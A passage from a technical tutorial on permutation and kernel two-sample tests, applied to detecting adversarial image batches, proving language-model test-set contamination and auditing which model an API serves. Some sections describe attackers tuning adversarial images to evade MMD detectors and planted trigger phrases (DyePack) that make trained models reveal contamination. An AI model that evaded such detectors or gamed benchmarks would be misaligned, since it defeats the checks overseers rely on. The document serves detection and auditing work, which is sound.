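MMD²ᵤ = Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / n(n−1) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / m(m−1) − 2 Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / nm.

It leaves out the comparison of each image with itself, which removes the bias but means that the estimate can be negative.

In a toy example, each image is represented by one number, its brightness, and σ = 1. The clean batch is {0, 1} and the incoming batch is {2, 3}. The similarity within each batch is e^(−1/2) = 0.607. The four similarities across batches are 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, which average 0.222. The estimate is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222, or about 0.77. Whether that is large depends on how much the estimate varies when both batches are clean.

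### A null distribution that depends on the images

A simpler kernel shows why this variation is hard to calculate. If each image is one number and k(x, y) = xy, then MMD² is the squared difference between the means of P and Q. When the means differ, the estimate is approximately Gaussian around a positive value. When they are equal, the difference between the sample means is approximately Gaussian around zero, so its square approximately follows a scaled chi-square distribution. Statisticians call the statistic degenerate in this case, because the Gaussian term that usually dominates is zero under the null hypothesis. The remaining term shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

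A Gaussian kernel compares infinitely many features at once, and each contributes its own square. For two batches of n images each, the limit theorem that Gretton and colleagues prove becomes

n · MMD²ᵤ → 2 Σₗ λₗ (zₗ² − 1),

where the zₗ are independent standard Gaussian variables. The weights λₗ are the eigenvalues of the kernel after centring, and they measure how much clean images vary along each feature. They depend on the kernel and on the unknown distribution P.

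The weights matter most far out in the tail. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by 3.09 standard deviations with probability 0.1%. The same threshold gives a false-alarm rate of about 2% if one weight dominates the sum, but close to 0.1% if thousands of small weights contribute equally. Larger batches do not remove the discrepancy, because the limit itself is not Gaussian.

### Estimating the limit or bounding the distance

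One way to set the threshold is to estimate the limiting distribution. Gretton and colleagues fit a Pearson curve, which belongs to a flexible family of distributions, to the estimated moments of the statistic. With 50 Gaussian observations per batch, the fit was good in the upper tail. A later method estimates the weights λₗ from the eigenvalues of the matrix of kernel values. Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022) point out in *A permutation-free kernel two-sample test* that the Pearson fit and a similar gamma fit lack even an asymptotic guarantee. The eigenvalue method has an asymptotic guarantee only for a kernel that stays fixed as the sample grows, but practitioners often set the bandwidth from the data, for example to the median distance between images.

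A concentration inequality gives a guarantee at every n without any estimate of the null distribution. Let K be the largest value the kernel can take, and let MMD_b be the biased estimate, which includes each image's comparison with itself. Gretton and colleagues show that a test has a false-alarm rate of at most α if it raises an alarm when

MMD_b ≥ √(2K/n) · (1 + √(2 ln(1/α))).

For K = 1, n = 100 and α = 5%, the threshold is 0.488. The threshold for the unbiased estimate of MMD² is (4K/√n) · √ln(1/α), which is 0.692 for the same values.

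Both thresholds are much higher than necessary. Suppose the data are single numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bandwidth is 1, and each batch has 100 observations. A threshold of about 0.15 for MMD_b would then give a false-alarm rate of 5% and detect a shift in the mean of 0.28 standard deviations about half the time. With the threshold of 0.488, the shift would have to be about 1.15 standard deviations to be detected as often.

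The test loses power because the bound must hold even for the worst-case distribution and because it exceeds the actual tail probability. The threshold for the unbiased estimate also shrinks like 1/√n, while the spread of the estimate on clean data shrinks like 1/n, so the threshold grows relative to the spread as the batch size n increases.

### Shuffling the images

A permutation test, which pools the two batches and reshuffles them, needs neither the limit nor a bound. Let T₀ be the statistic for the original batches, and let T₁, …, T_M be its values after M random shuffles of the pooled list.

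To apply the rank lemma, we need T₀, …, T_M to be exchangeable when nothing is wrong. Imagine one extra random shuffle before the procedure starts. If the images are exchangeable, this changes no probabilities. T₀ now comes from a random ordering, and each later statistic comes from a fresh shuffle of that ordering. A fresh shuffle produces an ordering that is independent of the one before it, so all M + 1 orderings are independent and uniformly random. Given the images, the M + 1 statistics are therefore independent draws from one distribution, which makes them exchangeable. By the lemma,

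p = (1 + number of shuffled statistics ≥ T₀) / (M + 1)

is at most α with probability at most α. The argument works for any statistic, any batch size and any number of shuffles.

The added 1 counts the original split. If an operator leaves it out and uses 100 shuffles at α = 0.1%, the detector raises an alarm whenever no shuffled statistic reaches T₀. This happens by chance about once in 101 tests, ten times as often as intended. At α = 5% with 1,000 shuffles, the same omission raises the false-alarm rate only to 5.1%.

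A small batch limits how small the p-value can be. In the toy example, four numbers can be split into two pairs in only three ways. The original split gives 0.77, and the other two give −0.12 and −0.64. The original value is the largest of the three, so p is about 1/3, and making the incoming images even brighter would not lower it.

With five images in each batch, there are 252 ways to choose the first batch, but swapping the two batches leaves the MMD unchanged, so only 126 splits are distinct. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/126, or 0.79%, so the detector can raise an alarm at α = 1% but not at 0.1%. More random shuffles do not lower this limit, since about 79 in every 10,000 reproduce the original split. A larger reference batch does lower it, because five incoming images and 500 clean ones can be split in about 270 billion ways. With a single incoming image and n clean ones,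 there are n + 1 splits, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), the same as for the prompt filter.

The guarantee is marginal, so it averages over reference batches as well as incoming ones. For a test at α = 5% that compares the mean of a single feature in two equally large batches, the false-alarm rate is only 0.6% if the reference mean is exactly right. If the reference mean is off by two of its standard errors, the rate is 22% until the operator replaces the reference batch. With ten times as many reference images as incoming ones, an error of two standard errors in the reference mean gives a rate of about 8%.

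### Avoiding the shuffles with cross-MMD

Computing the statistic takes time proportional to the square of the number of images, and a test with 200 shuffles computes it 201 times. Shekhar and colleagues propose cross-MMD, which computes its statistic only once. They split each batch in half and use only the kernel values between the first halves and the second halves.

The test splits each batch in half and uses the second halves to define a function that scores an image by its average similarity to one second half minus its average similarity to the other. It then compares the mean scores of the two first halves, much like a t-test. Once the second halves are fixed, each mean is an ordinary average of independent terms, which removes the degeneracy. Dividing the difference in means by its estimated standard deviation gives a statistic with a standard Gaussian limit, so the threshold at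 α = 5% is 1.645 for any kernel and any benign distribution that satisfies mild conditions.

The test is hundreds of times faster but less powerful, needing roughly √2 (about 1.4) times as many images to detect small differences equally well. Its false-alarm guarantee is also asymptotic, but it is stronger than most such guarantees because it holds even when the kernel, the data distribution and the number of dimensions change as the sample grows.

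That extra generality is useful for images, which have many dimensions. Shekhar and colleagues also tried two fast kernel tests whose chi-square thresholds assume a fixed dimension. These had high false-alarm rates in small samples, especially when there were more dimensions than observations. For batches of 50 images, there is little reason to accept an asymptotic guarantee, because shuffling a 100-by-100 matrix of kernel values takes very little time. Cross-MMD is more useful for batches of many thousands, where the Gaussian approximation is also better.

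### Dependent images and the wild bootstrap

Permutation can fail when images within a batch depend on one another, because shuffling destroys the dependence that made the original statistic vary. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, propose a method for such data. The wild bootstrap leaves the images in order and multiplies their contributions by random numbers. For two batches of n images, let

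hᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xⱼ, yᵢ).

The average of hᵢⱼ over all pairs i ≠ j is another unbiased estimate of MMD². Multiplying each hᵢⱼ by WᵢWⱼ, where the W's are random with mean zero, gives an imitation of the statistic under the null hypothesis. To preserve dependence between neighbours, the multipliers change gradually:

Wₜ = e^(−1/l) Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) εₜ,

where the εₜ are independent standard Gaussian variables. A larger l keeps the multipliers similar over a longer stretch of images.

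The theory shows that the approximate null distribution converges to the real one as n grows, if dependence between distant images fades quickly enough. It doesn't bound the difference between them for a batch of 50 images. The usual theorem for independent data is also asymptotic, including the version that *A kernel log-rank test of independence for right-censored data* (2019) restates.

The exception is when each W is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Setting Wᵢ to −1 then has the same effect on the statistic as swapping xᵢ and yᵢ, so the wild bootstrap is a permutation test that uses only swaps within pairs. For exchangeable images, this test is exact at every n. Multipliers that preserve dependence do not correspond to swaps, so they do not provide this finite-sample guarantee.

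### An early success and a failure

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) applied the MMD test to handwritten digits (the MNIST data set), Android malware and medical data. They used a Gaussian kernel, 10,000 resamplings and α = 5%. Clean batches passed about 95% of the time, as expected at that α. The researchers counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size if all 200 repetitions of the test rejected.

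The test needed only 50 adversarial inputs to detect most attacks. On digits, it needed 10 to detect an attack on a support vector machine and 100 to detect another attack that altered about 20 pixels per image. Even with 500 images, it could not reliably detect an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per image. Grosse and colleagues noted that the test can show that a batch contains adversarial images but not which ones.

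Later that year, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detection methods against a stronger attack, which uses optimisation to find small changes. The MMD test did not detect the attack in a set of 100 images or, on CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs, in the entire test set of 10,000. The test still accepted clean images. Carlini and Wagner argued that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples, because the MMD was among the most powerful tests available for data with many dimensions.

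The false-alarm guarantee still held, but it places no limit on missed attacks, and no two-sample test is guaranteed to detect every difference at a fixed sample size. Gretton and colleagues prove this by example. Suppose n² images are drawn from P, and Q is the uniform distribution over them. A batch of n images from Q has no repeats at least 60% of the time, and it is then indistinguishable from a batch drawn from P. (The paper gives 63%, which is slightly too high for large n.) A failure to reject with 10,000 images could therefore mean either that adversarial images were distributed like natural ones or that the kernel was a poor choice.

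### Three proposed causes

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* that the distributions do differ. They reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 and traced it to three factors: a Gaussian kernel on pixels measures image similarity poorly, earlier work had not tuned the bandwidth, and adversarial images may not be independent.

For the first problem, they passed each image through a classifier trained on natural images and took the output of its second-to-last layer. These features reflect what the classifier takes the image to show, which is what an attack disrupts. Their kernel is

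k(x, y) = [(1 − ε₀) s(x, y) + ε₀] q(x, y),

where s is a Gaussian kernel on the features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, and ε₀ lies between 0 and 1. Keeping some weight on the pixels ensures that the MMD is zero only if the distributions are equal. The test is called SAMMD, for semantic-aware MMD.

Gao and colleagues then tuned ε₀ and the two bandwidths to maximise an estimate of the ratio MMD²/σ₁, where σ₁ sets the standard deviation of the MMD² estimate under attack. They used this ratio because the MMD² estimate is approximately Gaussian when P and Q differ, and for large n the detection rate depends mainly on the ratio. They tuned on 500 clean and 500 adversarial images and tested on other images. They handled the third problem with the wild bootstrap.

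SAMMD had the highest detection rate of the tests compared, on six attacks and with perturbations of 6 to 20 brightness levels out of 255. At α = 5%, its false-alarm rate was 5.3% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and 4.9% on Tiny-ImageNet. These results answered Carlini and Wagner's objection for the attacks in the study, but the kernel had been trained on 500 examples of the attack, and a defender who sees only ten suspicious images has no comparable training data.

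Two other versions, which used features from earlier adversarial detectors, had false-alarm rates far above 5%. Gao and colleagues attribute this to features that are sensitive to any perturbation. But sensitivity alone would not invalidate a permutation test, because exchangeable images have exchangeable features if the same fixed function processes every image. The excess false alarms must come from a difference in how the two batches were processed or from the resampling method.

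### Whose dependence causes false alarms

Only the third factor, dependence among the images, affects the test's validity. Gao and colleagues built two sets of dependent adversarial images, one by attacking the classifier's own training images and the other by attacking each test image four times. When both batches came from the same set, an ordinary MMD test rejected more often than the intended 5% of the time. Using the wild bootstrap brought the rate back to that level.

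In that experiment, however, both batches were adversarial. A deployed detector compares incoming images with clean ones, and it can raise a false alarm only if the incoming images are clean too. Gao and colleagues define the problem so that clean images are independent draws from one distribution. Under this assumption, a permutation test has a valid false-alarm rate at every batch size, and dependence among adversarial images affects only the detection rate.

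Dependence among clean images causes false alarms. Suppose the 50 incoming images are video frames, five nearly identical ones from each of ten scenes, while the 50 reference images are independent. The incoming batch effectively contains only ten independent images, so the variance of its mean is five times as large as for 50 independent ones. The difference between the two batch means then has about three times the variance estimated by shuffling images between the batches. For a test of a single feature at α = 5%, the false-alarm rate rises to about 26%, and it is higher still for a kernel that compares many features.

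The wild bootstrap could help here, but only with multipliers that change slowly from one frame to the next. Gao and colleagues used l = 0.2, which makes the correlation between neighbouring multipliers e^(−5), or about 0.7%, so the bootstrap preserves almost no dependence. They chose this l from eight candidates because it brought the false-alarm rate on natural images closest to 5%, so the reported rates partly reflect tuning.

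If the operator knows which images depend on each other, it is better to shuffle them as groups. For example, if each scene contributes five frames in both batches, the operator can shuffle whole scenes instead of frames. The test is then exact as long as the scenes are exchangeable, although the effective sample size is the number of scenes.

### Choosing a kernel without losing validity

SAMMD's false-alarm guarantee is asymptotic because the method uses a wild bootstrap, not because it chooses its kernel with an asymptotic formula. When clean images are independent, a user could replace the bootstrap with a permutation test. This test is exact if the test images played no part in training, because the kernel is fixed once training ends and the images remain exchangeable under the null hypothesis. With this test, an inaccurate formula leads to a worse kernel and more missed attacks, but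 not to more false alarms.

Choosing the kernel on the same images used for the test can raise the false-alarm rate. With 20 kernels whose tests are independent, at least one would flag a clean batch at the 5% level 64% of the time. Holding out images to choose the kernel avoids this but leaves fewer for the test. Splitting ten incoming images and ten clean ones in half leaves five of each, and the smallest possible p-value from a permutation test is then 0.79%.

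MMDAgg, another kernel test, uses all the images for testing. It computes the MMD with several bandwidths and raises an alarm if any of them exceeds its own threshold. It sets these thresholds by resampling, so that the chance of at least one false alarm is at most α. This accounts for the correlation between kernels, which makes the test less conservative than dividing α by the number of kernels. The guarantee holds at every sample size.

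### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) remains common in work on adversarial examples. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) tunes an MMD to detect adversarial images, then trains a denoiser to reduce the distance between adversarial and clean images. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses the MMD to measure how far perturbations shift a network's internal representations, with 1,000 examples in each group and 1,000 permutations. Similar comparisons work on batches of queries to a language model and on the outputs of a model behind an API.

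*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that the MMD mainly responds to shifts in the average features of a batch, while adversarial images often differ in the spread of their features. The paper's variance discrepancy statistic compares this spread directly. A second statistic measures how each image's features change when random noise is added, since adversarial images tend to lie close to a classifier's decision boundary. USAD combines the two statistics and sets its threshold by permutation.

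The table gives detection rates at α = 5% for a standard attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier that changes brightness by up to 4 levels out of 255. MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL are other tests that combine several kernels.

| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29% | 49% | 83% |
| MMDAgg | 34% | 48% | 91% |
| MMD-FUSE | 52% | 89% | 100% |
| MMD-DUAL | 75% | 98% | 100% |
| Variance discrepancy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
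| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On clean batches of 50 images, all the tests had false-alarm rates between 3% and 6%, so the large differences in detection come from the choice of statistic. Attacks are harder to detect in batches that also contain clean images. When only ten of the 50 images were adversarial, SAMMD raised an alarm 5% of the time, no more often than chance, while USAD did so 35% of the time and the variance discrepancy alone 78% of the time.

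Zhou and colleagues prove that USAD's false-alarm rate is at most α at every batch size. USAD sets the weights for its two statistics by resampling clean reference images, then keeps those weights fixed during the shuffles. The guarantee is exact only if the images used to set the weights are not also in the test, for the same reason as with a trained kernel.

The theorem also covers only clean images from the same distribution as the reference batch. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the test detects any difference in distribution that its statistic can measure, whether or not an attacker caused it. A new camera or a change of season could therefore make it flag clean images. They suggest running the test on successive windows of traffic and sending flagged windows to other defences or to a person. At α = 5%, a system that checks 1,000 clean windows a day would flag about 50 of them, so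 a busy service would need a much lower α and batches large enough for the test to achieve it.

An attacker who knows the test statistic can try to keep it small while still fooling the classifier. In experiments with ten images, such attacks reduced the detection rate of the variance discrepancy from 100% to 19%, and with 50 images the rate was still only 61%. USAD was harder to evade, with a detection rate of 82% for ten images and 99.8% for 20.

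## Proving that a language model was trained on a test set

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call test-set contamination. A contaminated model may score well from memory. Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer contamination from the model's outputs, and a false alarm means wrongly accusing a developer of training on the test set.

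*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) presents two tests for whether a language model was trained on a test set. The first has an exact false-alarm bound but cannot produce very small p-values. The second can produce them, but its guarantee is only asymptotic.

### What the published order reveals

If the examples in a benchmark file are exchangeable, their order is arbitrary, so a model that never trained on the file should assign about the same probability to the published order as to a random shuffle of the same examples. Training on the file raises the probability of its text in the published order, so a contaminated model tends to assign a higher probability to that order than to shuffles.

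The null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the data set. The comparison is fair to models of any quality, because every shuffle contains the same questions. The test requires only the log-probabilities that the model assigns to text, not its weights or training data.

### The permutation test

The tester joins all the examples in their published order and records the log-probability L₀ of the whole text. It then shuffles the examples m times and counts the shuffles with a log-probability of at least L₀. As with shuffled image batches, the p-value is that count plus 1, divided by m + 1. If the examples are exchangeable, the false-alarm rate is at most α for any benchmark size and any m.

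With m shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m+1), and the model must process the entire benchmark again for each shuffle. A p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ would take about 50 billion shuffles. A single accusation rarely needs a p-value that small, but an audit of many models and benchmarks has to divide α among its tests. With 27 tests and an overall level of 1%, each test needs at least 2,699 shuffles to reach significance.

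### The sharded test

The second test divides the benchmark into r shards of consecutive examples. For each shard, the tester computes

sᵢ = log-probability of the published order − average log-probability of m shuffles of that shard.

For a clean model, each sᵢ has mean zero. The tester applies a one-sided t-test to the r values and raises an alarm if their average is significantly above zero.

Unlike the permutation test, the sharded test has no floor on p, because Student's t distribution has an infinite tail. It also requires less of a contaminated model. The published order must be more probable than the average shuffle, consistently across shards, whereas the permutation test requires it to be more probable than nearly every shuffle.

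The t-test is exact only if the sᵢ are Gaussian. Oren and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate converges to α, assuming independent examples and finite variance. Their theorem states the limit as m grows, which in their algorithm is the number of shuffles, but the proof applies the central limit theorem to an average over shards, so the number of shards, r, must grow instead. They suggest that Berry–Esseen bounds could give a finite-sample version. For an average of 50 terms, however, the Berry–Esseen bound on the error in the false-alarm rate is at least 6.6 percentage points, which is too loose to certify a test at the 1% level.

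### Five skewed shards

Suppose each shard has 20 examples, one of which has an unusual format. If that example comes first, it disrupts the model's predictions for the rest and lowers the shard's log-probability by 20. Otherwise the order makes almost no difference. A random order puts that example first one time in 20, so the average over many shuffles is 1 below the usual value. The statistic sᵢ is therefore about +1 with probability 95% and about −19 with probability 5%, which gives it a mean of zero, as the null hypothesis requires.

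With five shards, there is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that none of them has the odd example first in the published order. The tester might then see

0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2.

The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.158, so t = 14.1. With 4 degrees of freedom, p is about 0.00007. A test with a nominal level of 1% thus raises a false alarm 77% of the time. The rate is still 60% with ten shards and 7.7% with 50, and in those 7.7% of cases p would be below 10⁻³⁰. Extra shuffles would not help, since they only make the averages more precise.

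This example is deliberately extreme. It uses the weakness that Bahadur and Savage identified in the t-test, a mean that depends on a rare, very large value. Skew in the other direction makes the test conservative. Such skew could arise if a few orders put near-duplicate questions side by side and so raise the log-probability.

The log-probabilities from the sharded test would also support an exact test. For a clean model, the published order of each shard is interchangeable with that shard's m shuffles, separately for every shard. The tester can therefore pick one of the m+1 orders at random from each shard, sum the log-probabilities, and compare the result with the total for the published orders. Repeating this a billion times takes only additions, with no further use of the model, and lets p fall to about 10⁻⁹. The number of repetitions would set this floor, since 50 shards with 51 shuffles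 each allow about 10⁸⁶ combinations. This version requires only exchangeable examples and is valid at any r, including in the example with five shards.

### Planted test sets

To measure the detection rate, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets, with the test sets making up less than 0.1% of the training data. They shuffled each set first, which makes it exchangeable by construction. The permutation test used 100 shuffles, and the sharded test used 50 shards with about 50 shuffles each.

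| Planted test set | Copies in training data | p, permutation test | p, sharded test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.485 | 0.478 |
| OpenbookQA | 1 | 0.544 | 0.462 |
| MNLI | 10 | floor (about 0.01) | 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | floor | 3.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Natural Questions | 10 | floor | numerically zero |
| Four others | 50–100 | floor | numerically zero |

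At the 5% level, both tests detect the same seven sets and miss the same three, so the table shows no difference in power. The sharded test used about half the computation, and its power advantage appears only at much stricter levels. Its smallest p-values are strong evidence of contamination, but their exact values depend on a Gaussian approximation far beyond the range where 50 shards can support it.

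A second model was trained on data containing one to seven copies of each test set. The sharded test caught some of the sets with two or four copies, and Oren and colleagues put the threshold for detection at around four. They also varied the number of shards on the sets of 1,000 examples and found that detection was best with 10 to 20. Using more shards leaves fewer examples in each. Results were poor with fewer than ten shards, which they attribute to having too few values for a t-test.

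### Results on public models

Oren and colleagues then tested LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL on eight public benchmarks, using 50 shards and 250 shuffles per shard. Outside MMLU, a collection of 57 subject tests, the only low p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They warn that correcting for multiple tests would make this result borderline significant.

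They also ran the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers, which could not have seen the benchmarks. On most of them the p-values were unremarkable, but on MMLU's world history and European history files they were numerically zero. GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, gave the same result. These are false alarms, probably because consecutive history questions share a source passage. Keeping related questions together makes the text easier to predict for any model, even one that never saw the file.

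Oren and colleagues dropped the 14 files that the test flagged for either LLaMA2 or Mistral, then combined each model's p-values for the other 43. The combined p-value was 0.014 for LLaMA2 and 0.011 for Mistral. They call this heuristic evidence because the filtering voids the guarantee.

### Benchmarks with a meaningful order

The history files violate both tests' assumption that examples are exchangeable. An exact permutation test is no safer here than the t-test, because its bound also depends on that assumption. Sorting by topic, grouping questions by source and placing edited versions next to originals all make the published order differ systematically from a random one. Oren and colleagues ask benchmark creators to shuffle their data before release and announce that they did so, which would guarantee exchangeability.

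Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, applied the sharded test to seven models and seven benchmarks and flagged 45 of the 49 pairs. They report no results for a control model that could not have seen the data. Some of the benchmarks group related examples, which may partly explain the high count. For example, XQuAD lists several questions about each paragraph, and FLORES has consecutive sentences from the same article. They also set their threshold at 1/(1+768), the smallest p-value the permutation test can give, but this value has no special meaning for a t-test.

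*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) used the exact test with 10,000 shuffles and included older, non-medical models as controls. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, LLaVA-OneVision had a p-value of 0.0020. But the control model BLIP-2 had a p-value of 0.0016, so Xu and colleagues attributed both results to the benchmark's grouping by source slide. The result for Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE-En was more convincing. Its p-value was 0.0005 (0.0135 after correction for 27 tests), while two control models had p-values of 0.31 and 0.97.

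They also report contamination of all five medical and general models tested on a public copy of OmniMedVQA, while the control, BLIP-2, was clean at p = 1.000. That p-value means that practically every shuffle was more probable than the published order, which should happen only about once in 2,000 tests if the data are exchangeable. The order evidently affects even a model presumed not to have seen the benchmark, so the five low p-values could also come from the benchmark's structure.

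Shuffling a benchmark before release would not make the tests on different models independent. The guarantee averages over all the orders the benchmark might have had, but every model is tested on the same released order. If clean models happen to assign that order a high probability, several of them may trigger false alarms together.

### Contaminated models that the test missed

Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, deliberately trained two models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B, on three benchmarks for 36 epochs. They used each benchmark's English original or a translation into one of seven languages, which gave 48 contaminated models. The six trained on English originals scored between 92% and 98% on the benchmark they had memorised. The test of Oren and colleagues flagged only three of the 48 at the 5% level: both models trained on the English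 version of MathQA, and one trained on a German translation of MMLU. It flagged none of the six pairings of a clean model with a benchmark.

These misses reflect low power and do not undermine the test's validity. The misses in the translated cases are unsurprising because those models never saw the English text whose order the test examines. Chance alone would produce about two alarms in these 42 cases at the 5% level, so the single German hit is weak evidence of detection. The four missed English cases are more informative. A model can memorise all the answers without learning their order if training presents each question separately or reshuffles the questions every epoch. The experiment also provides little evidence about validity, because zero alarms in six clean cases is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 46%.

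In *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024) found similarly low power with a much smaller version of the test. They used 100 examples in ten shards, with 25 shuffles per shard, and detected one of the six benchmark splits on which they had fine-tuned LLaMA-2-70B. The fine-tuning data also had longer worked solutions in place of the original answers. They could not run the test on GPT-4 or Claude 3 because it requires access to log-probabilities.

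A non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that a model wasn't trained on the test set. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless used the sharded test as one of three screens to select ten supposedly uncontaminated models from 14 candidates. The other two screens offer some protection, but a model trained on the questions in a different order could easily pass the sharded test.

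### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Benchmark creators can avoid the exchangeability problem by adding their own randomness. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds questions that contain trigger phrases and labels each trigger with a randomly chosen answer. A model trained on the benchmark learns to give that answer whenever the phrase appears. With B triggers and K possible answers, the number of triggers for which a clean model gives the assigned answer follows a binomial distribution with B trials and success probability 1/K. The false-alarm rate can therefore be computed exactly for any B, and the smallest possible p-value, K⁻ᴮ, falls exponentially as the creator adds triggers.

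With eight triggers and ten answer options, the probability of seven or more matches by chance is 7.3 × 10⁻⁷. All five models that Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned on a modified version of MMLU-Pro had at least seven matches. The method needs only the model's answers, so it works through an ordinary API, but it cannot be used for benchmarks that are already public.

The order of the training data can serve the same purpose. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) test whether someone built a model from a developer's earlier one. Language models memorize recent training examples better, so their test correlates the suspect model's log-probabilities with the order in which the developer used the examples. If the developer shuffled the data at random, reshuffling that order gives an exact p-value whatever the data contain.

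The test converts the rank correlation to a p-value with Student's t distribution, which can give very small p-values without many shuffles. These p-values are approximate, although the paper calls them exact, because the t distribution only approximates the null distribution of a rank correlation. The approximation is close for thousands of examples. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. The test also indicated (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that the developers of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model, had trained it on a different version of the data than they documented.

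Other recent methods look for individual training examples or use a model's internal activations. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) limits the false identification rate, which is the expected share of flagged items that were not in the training data. The actual share varies around its average, but varies less with larger calibration sets. *Excess Separability* (2026) presents an activation-based detector that explicitly requires an exchangeable reference set. It gives three ways to construct such a set and identifies existing evaluation sets that don't meet the requirement.

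## Checking which model an API is serving

Many companies offer language models through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns text. Customers cannot see which model produced the text. A provider can save money by quantising the model (storing its weights with fewer bits) or by sending some requests to a cheaper model. It may also add a hidden system prompt (instructions placed before the customer's text) or misconfigure its software.

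If the model's weights are public, an auditor can run a reference copy and generate as many benign responses as the budget allows, including a fresh calibration set for every test. Deciding what counts as benign is harder, because two legitimate copies of a model rarely behave identically.

### Comparing completions

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the audit as a two-sample test. The auditor collects N prompt–completion pairs from the reference copy and N from the API, picking each prompt at random from a fixed list. Under the null hypothesis, the API and the reference copy have the same distribution of completions for every prompt. The statistic is the MMD from the image tests, with a kernel for text. This kernel counts the positions where two completions have the same token, and is zero if their prompts differ.

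With this kernel, the MMD depends only on how often each token occurs at each position. If one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability, the MMD between them is zero. A kernel that checks whether two completions are identical would detect this difference, but it does poorly in small samples because long completions almost never match exactly.

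In the main simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, completions of up to 50 tokens and α = 5%. With an average of ten samples per prompt from each side, the median detection rate was 77.4% across quantised and watermarked versions of five models, but results varied widely. The test always detected a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B but detected the 8-bit version only 8% of the time, barely above the 5% expected by chance.

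### Which p-values are exact

The auditor can simulate the null distribution by drawing both samples from the reference copy, computing the MMD, and repeating this B times. If the API is serving the same model, the observed value and the B simulated values are independent draws from one distribution, so the p-value formula for shuffled image batches, applied to the simulated values, is valid at any N. Shuffling the pooled pairs is also valid and needs no extra completions.

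Gao and colleagues leave out the formula's added 1 in both methods, so their p-values are only approximate. In their audit of commercial APIs, they reject when p is strictly below α. With 1,000 simulations and α = 1%, they therefore reject when at most nine simulated values reach the observed one, which happens by chance with probability 10/1,001, just under 1%. When they divide the 1% among three sets of prompts, each set is tested at the 0.33% level, but the actual rate of false rejections per set is 4/1,001, or 0.40%.

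The published experiments take two shortcuts that add further approximation. They reuse one set of simulated values for many tests, so an unlucky set affects all of them. At α = 5%, the false-alarm rate varies across sets of 1,000 values with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. The simulations also draw from a stored pool of completions (15,000 per prompt for the full-precision model) rather than from the model.

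When Gao and colleagues compared full-precision models with themselves at α = 5%, false-alarm rates were between 4% and 7%. In the stricter set-up for commercial APIs, with α = 1%, most rates were between 0% and 2%, but the test flagged the genuine Llama-3.1 8B 10% of the time on a coding task. Reusing the simulated values would rarely raise the rate above 2%, so some other difference between the simulated and tested samples probably caused the extra false alarms.

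### An audit of 31 endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one provider's version of one of four Llama models. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as genuine and counted a test as a rejection only if the API differed significantly from both. An honest provider matches at least one of the two, so the false-alarm rate stays at most α, but the test misses more altered models.

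They repeated each test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the tests rejected. If each test has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, Markov's inequality limits the chance of flagging an honest endpoint to 2%, however much the ten samples overlap. If the samples were independent, the limit would be about two in 100 million.

The audit flagged 11 endpoints: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, a different model. Each test cost less than a dollar.

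A flagged endpoint may still perform well. Every test rejected Fireworks' version of Llama-3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but that version solved 68% of the problems, compared with 67% for the full-precision reference. Perplexity's version solved 6%.

### One response per prompt

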